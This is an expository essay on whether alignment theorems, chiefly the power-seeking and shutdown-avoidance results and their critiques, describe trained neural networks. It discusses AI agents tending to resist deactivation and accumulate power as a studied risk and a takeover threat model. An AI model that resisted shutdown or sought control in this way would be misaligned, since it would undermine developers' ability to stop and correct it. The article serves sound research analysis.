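# Where alignment theorems stop describing trained neural networks

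## What a theorem needs before it describes a trained network

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that match what people want. Much of the research is experimental, but several of its best-known claims rest on theorems, most of which belong to four families. Power-seeking theorems are about which actions serve a wide range of possible goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes them as attempts to formalise the concern that artificial agents may seek power and disempower humanity in the process. Coherence theorems are about when an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions must be an expected utility maximiser, meaning that its choices maximise the probability-weighted average of a fixed utility function. No-free-lunch theorems are about how well a learner, or a method for working out what people want, can do if it starts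 with no assumptions about the problem. Undecidability results are about whether a single procedure could check every possible program for a property such as alignment.

A proof shows that a theorem's conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether anything in the world meets those premises. Einstein (1921) said of the propositions of mathematics, in the lecture *Geometry and Experience*, that "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality". Pythagoras' theorem, for example, holds for right-angled triangles on a flat surface. A triangle that runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it and back up to the pole has three right angles and three sides of about 10,000 kilometres, so the squares on two sides add up to twice the square on the third. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the Earth's surface is curved.

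A theorem could be exactly true of a real neural network, because a network is itself a piece of mathematics. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that code and equations specify a network and its training completely, whereas a physicist's equations are a model of some material thing. In practice, Nguyen argues, theory predicts little, because networks are enormously complicated and real data do not fit the clean hypotheses that make a proof manageable. Theorems about alignment face a further difficulty, because many of them are stated in terms of agents, preferences and optimal policies. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) observed in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that most earlier writing on the risks of advanced AI relied on abstract concepts of this kind, particularly from classical AI, without grounding them in modern machine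 learning.

### How training produces a network

A neural network is a function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the output to the units of the next layer. The weights and other similar adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and the largest networks have trillions of them. Designers choose how the units are arranged, which is called the architecture, and training sets the parameters.

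Training needs a cost function J, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. Gradient descent lowers J over many steps. At each step, the computer calculates ∂J/∂θ, the rate at which J changes with each parameter θ, and replaces θ with θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where ε is a small number called the learning rate. Each step usually uses a small random sample of the data. Hanada (2026) notes in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that the procedure finds only a local minimum, a point that no small change improves on, though a much better setting may exist elsewhere.

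According to a well-known theorem, a two-layer network can approximate any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as one likes. Hanada stresses that this guarantees only that good weights exist. The theorem doesn't specify how many units the network would need, which can be an enormous number, or whether gradient descent would ever find the weights. It therefore leaves open what a trained network will learn, which is mostly what people who train networks want to know.

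What a network learns depends on more than its training data. To extend an example of Hanada's, suppose every dog in a set of training photographs is a husky standing in snow, and no other picture has snow in it. A network that detects dogs and a network that detects snow then fit the data equally well. The inductive bias of an architecture and training method is their tendency to favour some of the solutions that fit the data over others. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report a widespread belief that deep networks lean towards simple functions, but researchers have made this precise only in very specific settings, and nobody has settled which notion of simplicity is right. Still, the bias can be strikingly consistent. For example, two quite different designs of image generator produce nearly identical pictures when they start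 from the same random noise.

### Policies, rewards and optimality

Theorems about agents usually concern a Markov decision process (MDP), a formal model in which an agent acts step by step. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the standard definition. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for which state follows each action, a reward function that assigns a number to what happens, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule giving what the agent does in each situation. If the agent receives rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, its return is

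R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

and an optimal policy is one that achieves the highest possible expected return.

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now and stop, or walk on and collect a reward of 2 three steps later. With a discount factor of γ, walking on is worth 2γ³. If γ = 0.9, that is about 1.46, so the optimal policy walks on. If γ = 0.7, it is about 0.69, so the optimal policy takes the 1. The optimal choice changes near γ = 0.79. A policy is optimal only relative to a reward function and a discount factor, and a theorem about optimal policies has both among its premises.

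Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning on example requests and good answers usually follows. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be another language model, an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests, or a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons to score outputs.

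This last stage closely fits the definition of an MDP. Yang and colleagues treat the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the old text with that token added as the next state. The reward is typically zero until the answer is complete, and γ is commonly 1. The trained language model is itself a policy in the formal sense, though not necessarily an optimal one. However, the states in this MDP contain only text. A theorem about an agent that might acquire money or lose its power supply needs a different MDP that includes those things, and someone has to specify it.

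### Four questions about any transfer

A bridge assumption is a claim outside a theorem that must hold for the theorem's conclusion to apply to a real object, which in alignment is a real network. For example, a surveyor who applies Pythagoras' theorem in a field assumes that the field is flat. This is strictly false because the Earth curves, but the error is too small to matter at the scale of a field. Bridge assumptions about networks often go unstated. Four questions help to find them, and several of these questions can reveal problems with the same theorem.

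1. Is a trained network the kind of object the theorem is about?
2. Does the theorem's "most" match what training tends to produce?
3. Do its limits or worst cases arise in practice?
4. Do its technical words, such as "power", "goal" or "aligned", mean what a reader takes them to mean?

On the kind of object, Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, identify one very common bridge assumption and call it the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. It is the belief that training yields a model that is actually optimal for its objective, across all the situations it will meet. They divide the shortfall into three parts. Approximation error arises because a finite network cannot represent the best possible function. Estimation error arises because the training data differ from the situations the model meets later. Optimisation error arises because the algorithm stops short of the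 best parameters for the data it has. All three occur in practice, so they conclude that the assumption almost surely fails. (They treat each part as zero or more. The optimisation part can in fact be negative, because stopping early sometimes gives a network that does better on new data, but the total cannot be.)

Showing that a network does not strictly meet a theorem's assumptions establishes fairly little, though, as the surveyor's field illustrates. Maier and colleagues accept that a trained model usually comes close to the ideal one on familiar kinds of input. They expect errors where features that occurred together in the training data appear separately, such as a dog without snow. Applying a theorem about optimal policies to a network requires an estimate of how far the network is from optimal on the inputs that matter, and a reason to think the conclusion still holds with a gap of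 that size.

The word "most" causes a different problem, which a pocket calculator illustrates. Almost all real numbers are irrational, meaning that they can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers. To prove this for the numbers between 0 and 1, we can list all the fractions in that range and cover the first with an interval of length δ/2, the second with one of length δ/4, and so on. The intervals have a total length of at most δ, and δ can be as small as we like, so the fractions take up no length at all. A number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is therefore irrational with probability 1. But an ordinary calculator stores only fractions, even for π, because it keeps a fixed number of digits. Predictions about the calculator's memory based on the theorem would be wrong every time, and the error would lie wholly in the bridge assumption that a calculator gets its numbers by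 a uniform random draw.

Training does not draw networks uniformly at random either, and it is unclear what a uniform draw would be. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, each between −1 and 1. The product of the weights is smaller than 0.1 in size about 33% of the time if all pairs of weights are equally likely, but 10% of the time if all products between −1 and 1 are equally likely. The meaning of "most networks" therefore depends on whether one counts parameter settings or the functions they compute, and inductive bias may favour something that is rare by either count.

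Limits can mislead in a similar way, though they are often very useful. Physicists derive the ideal gas law for an infinite number of particles, and it describes real gases well. Theorists also study networks with infinitely many units per layer. Simon and colleagues describe two such limits, which differ in how fast the initial weights shrink as the network widens. If they shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, the network's internal representations barely change during training, so it learns no new features. If the final layer's weights instead shrink in proportion to one over the width, the representations do change. Both results are correct, but a reader who knew only the first might conclude that very wide networks cannot learn features. The second limit is useful in practice because it lets engineers tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a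 much wider one, where it stays close to the best value. The theory does not fully explain why this works so well at realistic widths, so the evidence for it is largely experimental.

A worst-case result shows that at least one bad case exists, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, needs about 500 billion comparisons for a million items in the worst possible order and about 25 million on average if the order is random, and programmers still use it. Although an alignment guarantee that covers the worst case also covers every real case, an impossibility result that rests on a worst case may not apply to any case that comes up in practice, unless an adversary is looking for one.

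Technical words can mislead even where the mathematics fits perfectly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, represent human intentions as a collection of specific requirements and define alignment by whether success on the requirements used in training extends to requirements the system has not encountered. They prove how much independent evaluation is needed for rigorous evidence of alignment in this sense. They also say that choosing requirements that faithfully capture what people intend remains an open challenge. A system could therefore count as aligned under this definition and still do harm that none of the represented requirements covers. "Power" can be misread in the same way, since in a theorem it may be a number computed from an MDP, while a reader is likely to think of money and governments. Nguyen asks that terms make clear what someone is asserting,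 under what assumptions, and how far the conclusion extends.

### Why a more general theorem can say less

A theorem with weaker premises covers more systems, but its conclusion can include only what is true of all of them. Hanada's account of gradient descent gives an example. If the model is linear in its parameters, the cost J is the squared error and the data meet a mild condition, then J has exactly one minimum and a formula gives its location. If the model can be nonlinear and the cost can be any smooth function, the only guarantee left is that a small enough step lowers J wherever the gradient is not zero. The linear result covers hardly any networks in current use. The more general result covers a great many, but it does not establish how good the trained network will be.

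A more general theorem has fewer premises to check. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), from the impossibility family, presents its main results as independent of architecture and as applying to present and future systems, including superintelligent ones. If so, they apply to a given chatbot however it works inside. But a conclusion that holds for any architecture and training cannot distinguish a carefully trained system from a carelessly trained one. Its practical importance depends on how often the bad case occurs in each, which has to be measured on the systems themselves.

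## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

The best-known power-seeking theorem formalises the older, informal thesis of instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. For example, neither an agent that fetches coffee nor one that calculates digits of π can finish its task if someone switches it off. Sceptics replied that machines need not have a humanlike instinct for power.

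In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify this dispute without assuming any such instinct. They proved that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and, in many cases, to avoid shutdown. They broadened the result substantially before publishing the final version in 2021.

### Power as an average over goals

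The theorem concerns MDPs with finitely many states, in which the reward function R depends only on the state. Write V*(s, γ) for the highest expected return that the agent can get under R if it starts in state s with discount factor γ. Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average this quantity over a probability distribution D of reward functions:

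POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a sum over all future steps into something like a reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a state it can never leave collects that state's reward forever, so its POWER is the average value of one draw, which is 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there collects the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3. With k such states to choose from, POWER is k/(k + 1), so it rises with the number of futures the agent can choose among.

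POWER also depends on D. If D contains only the reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, shutdown has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that one state *tends* to have more POWER than another without choosing a particular D.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions of it produced by shuffling which state gets which reward. In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", "most" reward functions favour action a over action b if, in every orbit, at least as many versions strictly favour a as strictly favour b. The same definition works for POWER, with shuffled versions of D in place of shuffled reward functions.

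This definition applies even if we know exactly which reward function an agent has, because it doesn't require drawing a goal at random. But it then describes that function's shuffled versions as well as the function itself. The definition is also weaker than "most" in everyday use, because a tie satisfies it.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with a simplified version of Pac-Man. The player can go left and immediately be killed by a ghost, or go right and finish the game at either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

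| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survive |

Survival is best in four of the six shuffles and death in the other two. If the utilities are all different and there are n ways to survive, death is best in one shuffle out of every n + 1. In the full game, a living player can reach thousands of end states, so immediate death is best in a tiny share of shuffles.

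### Why the larger set of options wins

The general proof replaces end states with whole futures. If an agent follows a given policy from a given state, we can list how often it will visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of each entry in the list multiplied by that state's reward. The agent's options after an action are all the lists it can still bring about.

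Let A be the options after one action and B the options after another. B contains a copy of A if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every list in A into a list in B. In the Pac-Man example, swapping "death" with "cherry" turns the single long-run outcome of going left into one of the two long-run outcomes of going right.

Now take any reward function R for which the best option in A beats the best option in B, and let R′ be R with the rewards of the paired states swapped. Then

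best of A under R′ ≤ best of B under R < best of A under R ≤ best of B under R′.

The two outer inequalities hold because B contains the copy of A, and the middle one is what we assumed about R. B therefore beats A under R′. Swapping again restores R, so two different reward functions never lead to the same R′. Each version that favours A is thus matched with a different version that favours B, so at least as many versions favour B as favour A. The same claim with A and B exchanged is false if B also contains an option outside the copy that is the single best one for some reward function.

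Turner and colleagues use this argument to show that a state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at any discount factor. They also show that an action with the larger set of options tends to be optimal at any discount factor, provided the agent can reach the states behind the two actions only by taking those actions. When the agent maximises its long-run average reward, only where it ends up matters, and the required symmetry is much easier to find. Such an agent tends not to end up in any one particular resting state. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out in these models, so such agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues infer that these agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

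A more short-sighted agent can behave differently. Suppose the utilities of 10, 5 and 0 are rewards per step, the fruit are ten steps further away than the ghost, and the agent receives nothing on the way. If γ = 0.9, discounting reduces the value of a 10-reward fruit to about 3.5 at the starting point. The agent then prefers death whenever its reward is 5 or 10, which is the case in four of the six orders.

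### Which environments have the symmetry

The proof requires an exact copy, and it isn't obvious how many environments contain one. In a public online exchange, a critic who had counted about 19 non-trivial definitions in the paper asked Turner for a simple description of the environments the main claim covers. The critic argued that the theorems generally don't apply when transitions are random or the agent can undo an action, and may not apply when the agent can travel in cycles.

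The critic's example for randomness was a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves randomly. Dying immediately leads to one particular end state with certainty, but no policy does so once the player survives the turn, because the ghosts' positions are part of the state. Swapping the names of states can't turn a certain outcome into several possible ones, so the options after surviving contain no copy of the option of dying.

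The proof fails in such cases, and the conclusion can fail too. Suppose that going right leads to the cherry or the apple with equal probability and the player has no say in which. Survival is then optimal under four of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 1 and 0 to the cherry, the apple and death. But if the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, death is optimal under four of the six, because a certain 9 beats an even chance of 10 or 0. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to satisfy, and they leave environments with "almost similar" options to future work.

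Reversible actions are a problem for the theorem because the sets of options overlap. If an agent can step left, come back and then step right, going left first rules nothing out. However, such a choice also has little effect on POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

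The critic's more awkward example was a car on a one-way street with five places in a row where it can stop for good, the last of which is equivalent to shutdown. The first place has the most POWER, since every other place is still ahead. But a patient driver goes to the place with the highest reward. If the five rewards are all different, that place is beyond the first in 80% of the ways to shuffle the rewards among the places. Most reward functions therefore favour moving away from the state with the most POWER.

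Turner replied that the theorem's condition fails here because waiting can also lead to every place that driving on can reach. The result about where agents end up still holds, since only 20% of shuffles favour the last place. The paper's appendix contains a similar case, in which the action that leads to more POWER is a detour and has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal. Turner agreed that the paper needed a clearer explanation and offered a rule for agents that maximise average reward. Under this rule, one action tends to be both optimal and power-seeking compared with another if its long-run possibilities contain a copy of the other's and the two sets don't overlap. Shutdown always meets the second requirement, because an agent that is off can't go anywhere else.

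The critic also pointed out that the results depend on how one describes a state. Suppose every state includes a complete log of the agent's actions so far. Different histories then never lead to the same state, and if the agent always has the same number of actions, its possible futures form a tree that branches equally everywhere. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state in the tree has the same POWER. Turner agreed that instrumental convergence disappears for most goals over such states, but thought the log was unrealistic because it would have to keep recording the agent's choices after the agent was destroyed. Turner also expected the goals that people might actually give an agent to be more structured. That is plausible, but the theorem provides no evidence about which goals are likely.

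### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that even where the theorem applies, it does not support the conclusion that AI systems will disempower humanity. Agents might not pursue power even if it is useful for many goals, and those that do might not go to catastrophic lengths to get it. For example, money is useful for many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

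Thorstad's "premise shifting" objection is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe first needs a reason to think that an agent would try to disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown matters later in the argument, as a reply to people who say that we could simply switch such an agent off. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. POWER also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's.

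This objection succeeds against anyone who cites the theorem as proof of catastrophe. The best answer is that resistance to shutdown would be a serious problem even in an agent with a harmless goal, because developers rely on being able to stop and correct misbehaving systems. Power over the off switch also involves conflict, unlike power over the pizza, because an agent that acts to stay on can succeed only if the people who want to switch it off fail.

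To show that the threat might be easy to remove, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options elsewhere, and by the same theorem, optimal policies now tend to enter it. In the Pac-Man example, we could replace death with 98 dream states and keep the cherry and the apple. If all 100 utilities are different, a dream state has the highest utility in 98% of shuffles.

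Thorstad sees a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, engineers have an easy solution to the shutdown problem. If a sophisticated agent would instead regard all the dream states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents prefer, yet the argument that agents would find shutdown unattractive relies on that number.

Adding states changes the count without changing any particular agent, so the easy solution would not work. An agent that values the apple most will still go for the apple, however many sheep-counting states there are. A defender of the theorem would do better to accept that the dream states are alike and count only outcomes that a realistic goal would distinguish. Shutdown and Dreamland then each count as roughly one outcome, while the rest of the world still contains many, so the argument for shutdown avoidance still holds. But it now depends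 on a premise about which differences matter to the agent. Turner's reply about the action log relied on the same kind of premise.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that permutations of an agent's values are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged ones. Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street, −100 to robbing her, −150 to blackmailing her and −500 to murdering her. One of the crimes comes out best in three quarters of the permutations of these values. That doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would increase the proportion without making crime any more likely. Similarly, the values an agent has learned from reasonably good training data are not a random permutation.

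Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that some versions of a reward function may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one, but that it may still be hard to specify a version that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. On this reading, the theorem describes how few versions avoid rewarding power-seeking, not how likely designers are to specify one of them. The objection therefore shows that the count alone can't give a probability of power-seeking, but it doesn't show that training avoids harmful power-seeking.

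Thorstad's evidence that it might is fairly thin. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, and the model refused on moral grounds. This suggests that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes one, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model would do during a long task with real opportunities to gain control.

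### What random goals would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines what would follow if an agent's goals really were random. The paper assumes that every possible outcome has the same expected value to the agent, that values above and below this average are equally likely, and that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. When there are more than two, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one example with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

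Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that give the agent more choices later, which fits the theorem of Turner and colleagues. A further bias is towards keeping its desires unchanged, although Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. An agent that improves its own cognition, for example, may be less able to foresee its later choices, which leaves more to chance. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence would probably lead to an existential catastrophe.

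Gallow's conclusion differs from that of Turner and colleagues partly because Gallow divides outcomes more finely. Gallow argues that real agents can care about how they reach a result as well as about the result itself. For example, an agent that calculates digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize more computers. Gallow notes that Turner and colleagues start from coarser outcomes, which leave out such preferences. Gallow also doubts that extra options are always an advantage, since more options take longer to consider and may provoke resentment in those who have fewer.

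Tarsney is more sympathetic to convergence. In Tarsney's model, an expected utility maximiser moves through a decision tree, and its power is the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that it can bring about. Its utility function is random, with every way of shuffling utilities among the outcomes equally likely. No utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. If the position only contains a copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other, but not necessarily more likely.

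Most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank the options in all such choices in a way that predicts what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that finds one outcome worthless and the others perfect gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and the others worthless gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. To predict which position an agent will choose, we need to know what kind of utility function it is likely to have.

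These gaps matter less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected utility maximiser would want such power, unless it already had very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney therefore expects convergence results to be most predictive for AI systems with superhuman capabilities and a realistic opportunity to take control. The results may predict little if AI systems operate among many others of comparable strength, so that seeking power is risky and requires large sacrifices. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or close to it.

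### From the theorem to a trained network

In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticises people who mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof that power-seeking AI will inevitably destroy humanity. He thinks one hidden assumption in their argument is that a model single-mindedly pursues one coherent, narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex than that. The essay still treats power-seeking as a real risk, in a more moderate form.

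The theorem is precise, and Turner and colleagues state that it does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The criticism applies to the step from the theorem to real models. Some readers of the essay replied that the incentives are real, citing economics, biology and computer security, and that any sufficiently powerful system will respond to them. Others answered that a system can face an incentive without acting on it. A programming agent might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program, and still just write the program because its training shaped it to do that. The theorem takes an agent's goal as given and doesn't model training, so it can't settle this disagreement.

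To apply it to a trained network, we need at least these bridge assumptions:

- The network behaves almost optimally for some reward function over states of the world, including in unfamiliar situations and when it sees only part of its surroundings. Whether training gives networks such goals is a separate question.
- It gives the distant future enough weight for later options to matter.
- Its real options are close enough to the theorem's symmetry, despite randomness and actions that it can undo.
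- The states in the model match differences that the network's goal is sensitive to.
- Training does not reliably pick out the versions of a reward function that favour accepting shutdown.
- Higher POWER in the model means more control over people and resources in the world.

Turner and colleagues said they expected future work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli addressed the optimality requirement with a theorem that covers many other ways of making decisions.

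## The more general power-seeking theorem and the confidence it gave

Turner and Tadepalli removed the earlier proof's requirement that the agent choose its best option. They found it is enough that shuffling the inputs to the agent's decision procedure can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another, a property they call retargetability.

The resulting theorem covers far more kinds of decision-maker, including some training procedures, which made it look like much better evidence about real networks. However, the theorem is about most settings of a procedure, and drawing a conclusion from it about the setting people will use is as large a step as before.

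### The definition and the counting proof

Suppose a decision procedure takes a parameter θ and produces an outcome in a set A or a set B. The parameter might be a utility function, a single number or the reward function that developers use in training. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the outcome is in A. Then θ favours B if p(B | θ) is greater than p(A | θ). The orbit of θ is again the set of all its shuffled versions.

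The procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if one particular shuffle turns every setting that favours A into a setting that favours B. It is *n-fold retargetable* if each orbit has n shuffles φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions whenever they act on a setting that favours A:

1. Each shuffle produces a setting that favours B.
2. The new setting belongs to Θ, the set of permitted settings.
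3. Two different shuffles never produce the same new setting, even if they start from different ones.

According to the theorem, every orbit of an n-fold retargetable procedure contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. To prove this, suppose k settings in an orbit favour A, and apply φ₁ to each. A shuffle is reversible, so this gives k different settings. By the first two conditions, all k are permitted and favour B. Applying φ₂ to the original k settings gives another k, and by the third condition, none of these were in the first batch. After all n shuffles, we have nk settings that favour B. Those that favour A therefore make up at most 1/(n + 1) of the orbit.

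The four-to-two count in Pac-Man is the case n = 2. Turner and colleagues had left open whether a larger set of options strengthens the tendency, and this theorem shows that it does.

The tendency is not a ranking, though. A commenter on the paper pointed out that it can go round in a circle. Suppose a procedure chooses X, Y or Z with these probabilities:

| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
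| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

X is more likely than Y in two of the three settings, Y is more likely than Z in two, and Z is more likely than X in two, so we can't conclude that the procedure "tends to prefer" any of them overall.

### Which decision rules qualify

The proof does not use goals or intelligence, so it applies to some very simple rules. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a rule that takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and returns outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the outcome from A to B, so the rule is fivefold retargetable, and five of the six settings produce B.

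A rule that ignores its parameter and picks death, cherry or apple with equal probability also qualifies. Shuffles have no effect on this rule, but they don't need to, because it picks fruit with probability 2/3 at every setting and so never favours death. A "stubborn" rule that always picks death does not qualify, because every setting favours death and no shuffle changes that.

The random rule picks an end state and then reaches it, which takes skill. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who pressed buttons at random would soon die. Turner and Tadepalli compare the rule to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

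Much more sophisticated rules are retargetable too. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the theorem covers any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options, provided that the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one and the swaps leave the agent's full set of options unchanged. The names of the outcomes don't affect such a rule, so if we swap two outcomes along with their utilities, the probabilities swap as well. The rule is also at least as likely to choose from a set as from any part of that set. With these two facts, the chain of inequalities from the earlier proof works for probabilities of being chosen as well as for highest returns.

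This family includes agents that *minimise* expected utility and Boltzmann-rational agents. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each option with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's expected utility and T controls how random the choice is. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and T = 1, it picks the best outcome about 99.3% of the time. Of the six ways to assign those utilities to the three outcomes, it favours survival in the same four as a maximiser.

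The family also includes satisficers, which choose at random among all the options that are good enough. They can still tend to seek power even though they don't maximise. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the utilities are again 10, 5 and 0. If death has utility 0, only the two fruits meet the threshold, so the agent survives. If death has utility 5 or 10, death and one fruit meet the threshold, and the agent chooses each with probability 1/2. The satisficer therefore favours survival in two of the six orders, is evenly split in four, and never favours death.

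The caption to Turner and Tadepalli's own version of this example mistakenly gives the share that strictly favours survival as two-thirds, but their figures show one-third. The theorem still holds because it allows ties. But "satisficers tend to survive" is a generous description of an agent that has an even chance of dying in most orders.

Quantilisers are a more cautious design. They rank the options by expected utility and draw at random from the top fraction, using a base distribution that assigns each option an initial probability. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for a base distribution that gives all options equal probability. They conjecture that it extends to any base distribution in which every option in B is at least as likely as every option in A. A base distribution that makes power-gaining plans rare, perhaps because it imitates ordinary human behaviour, satisfies neither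 condition.

### What happens if developers choose the setting

Suppose the developers of the number rule always set the number to 1. The rule is still fivefold retargetable, and five of the six settings still favour B, but A happens every time. If the developers rolled a die instead, A would happen one time in six. The theorem is true in both cases because it counts settings and assumes nothing about which ones people use. If the rule read a number from 1 to 1,000,000, the ratio would rise to 999,999 to 1, but A would still happen every time if the developers always chose 1.

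To get a prediction, we need to assume that developers' choices are spread fairly evenly over the orbit, or at least don't concentrate on the settings that favour A. We can partly build this in by restricting Θ, the set of permitted settings, to reward functions that developers might realistically use. For example, if Θ contains only the number 1, every swap leads outside Θ, so the rule is no longer retargetable and the theorem gives no conclusion. If Θ contains 1 and 2, one permitted setting favours each outcome. But the result then depends on how well we choose Θ, and it still counts a popular reward function and an obscure one equally.

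Turner drew a stronger conclusion in an early informal account of the result. He argued that if an agent decides by expected utility and most of the outcomes it could reach with more power are bad, then alignment is hard because there are at least n ways for things to go wrong for every way they could go right. This inference fails for the number rule, whose developers can easily avoid the five wrong settings. The count matters only to the extent that developers don't know how to find a good setting, which may well be the case with reward functions for complicated tasks. Turner acknowledged ways around the difficulty when he wrote that we either have to "really know what we're doing" or need methods that make it hard to go wrong.

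In an online discussion, one participant objected that the theorem is about selection from a whole ensemble of agents, which is weaker than a proof that an agent will probably seek power. Elstner, who was defending the theorem, accepted this about Turner's papers but thought that later work came closer to a claim about particular agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites the 2022 result but warns that it describes tendencies across possible objectives, "not facts about any fixed agent". Thorstad expects many objections to the original theorem to apply to its extensions. One that clearly applies is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what permutations of those values would favour.

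### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items, to argue that the theorem will eventually apply to trained agents. They ask whether an agent will leave the first room. Leaving would give it many more options.

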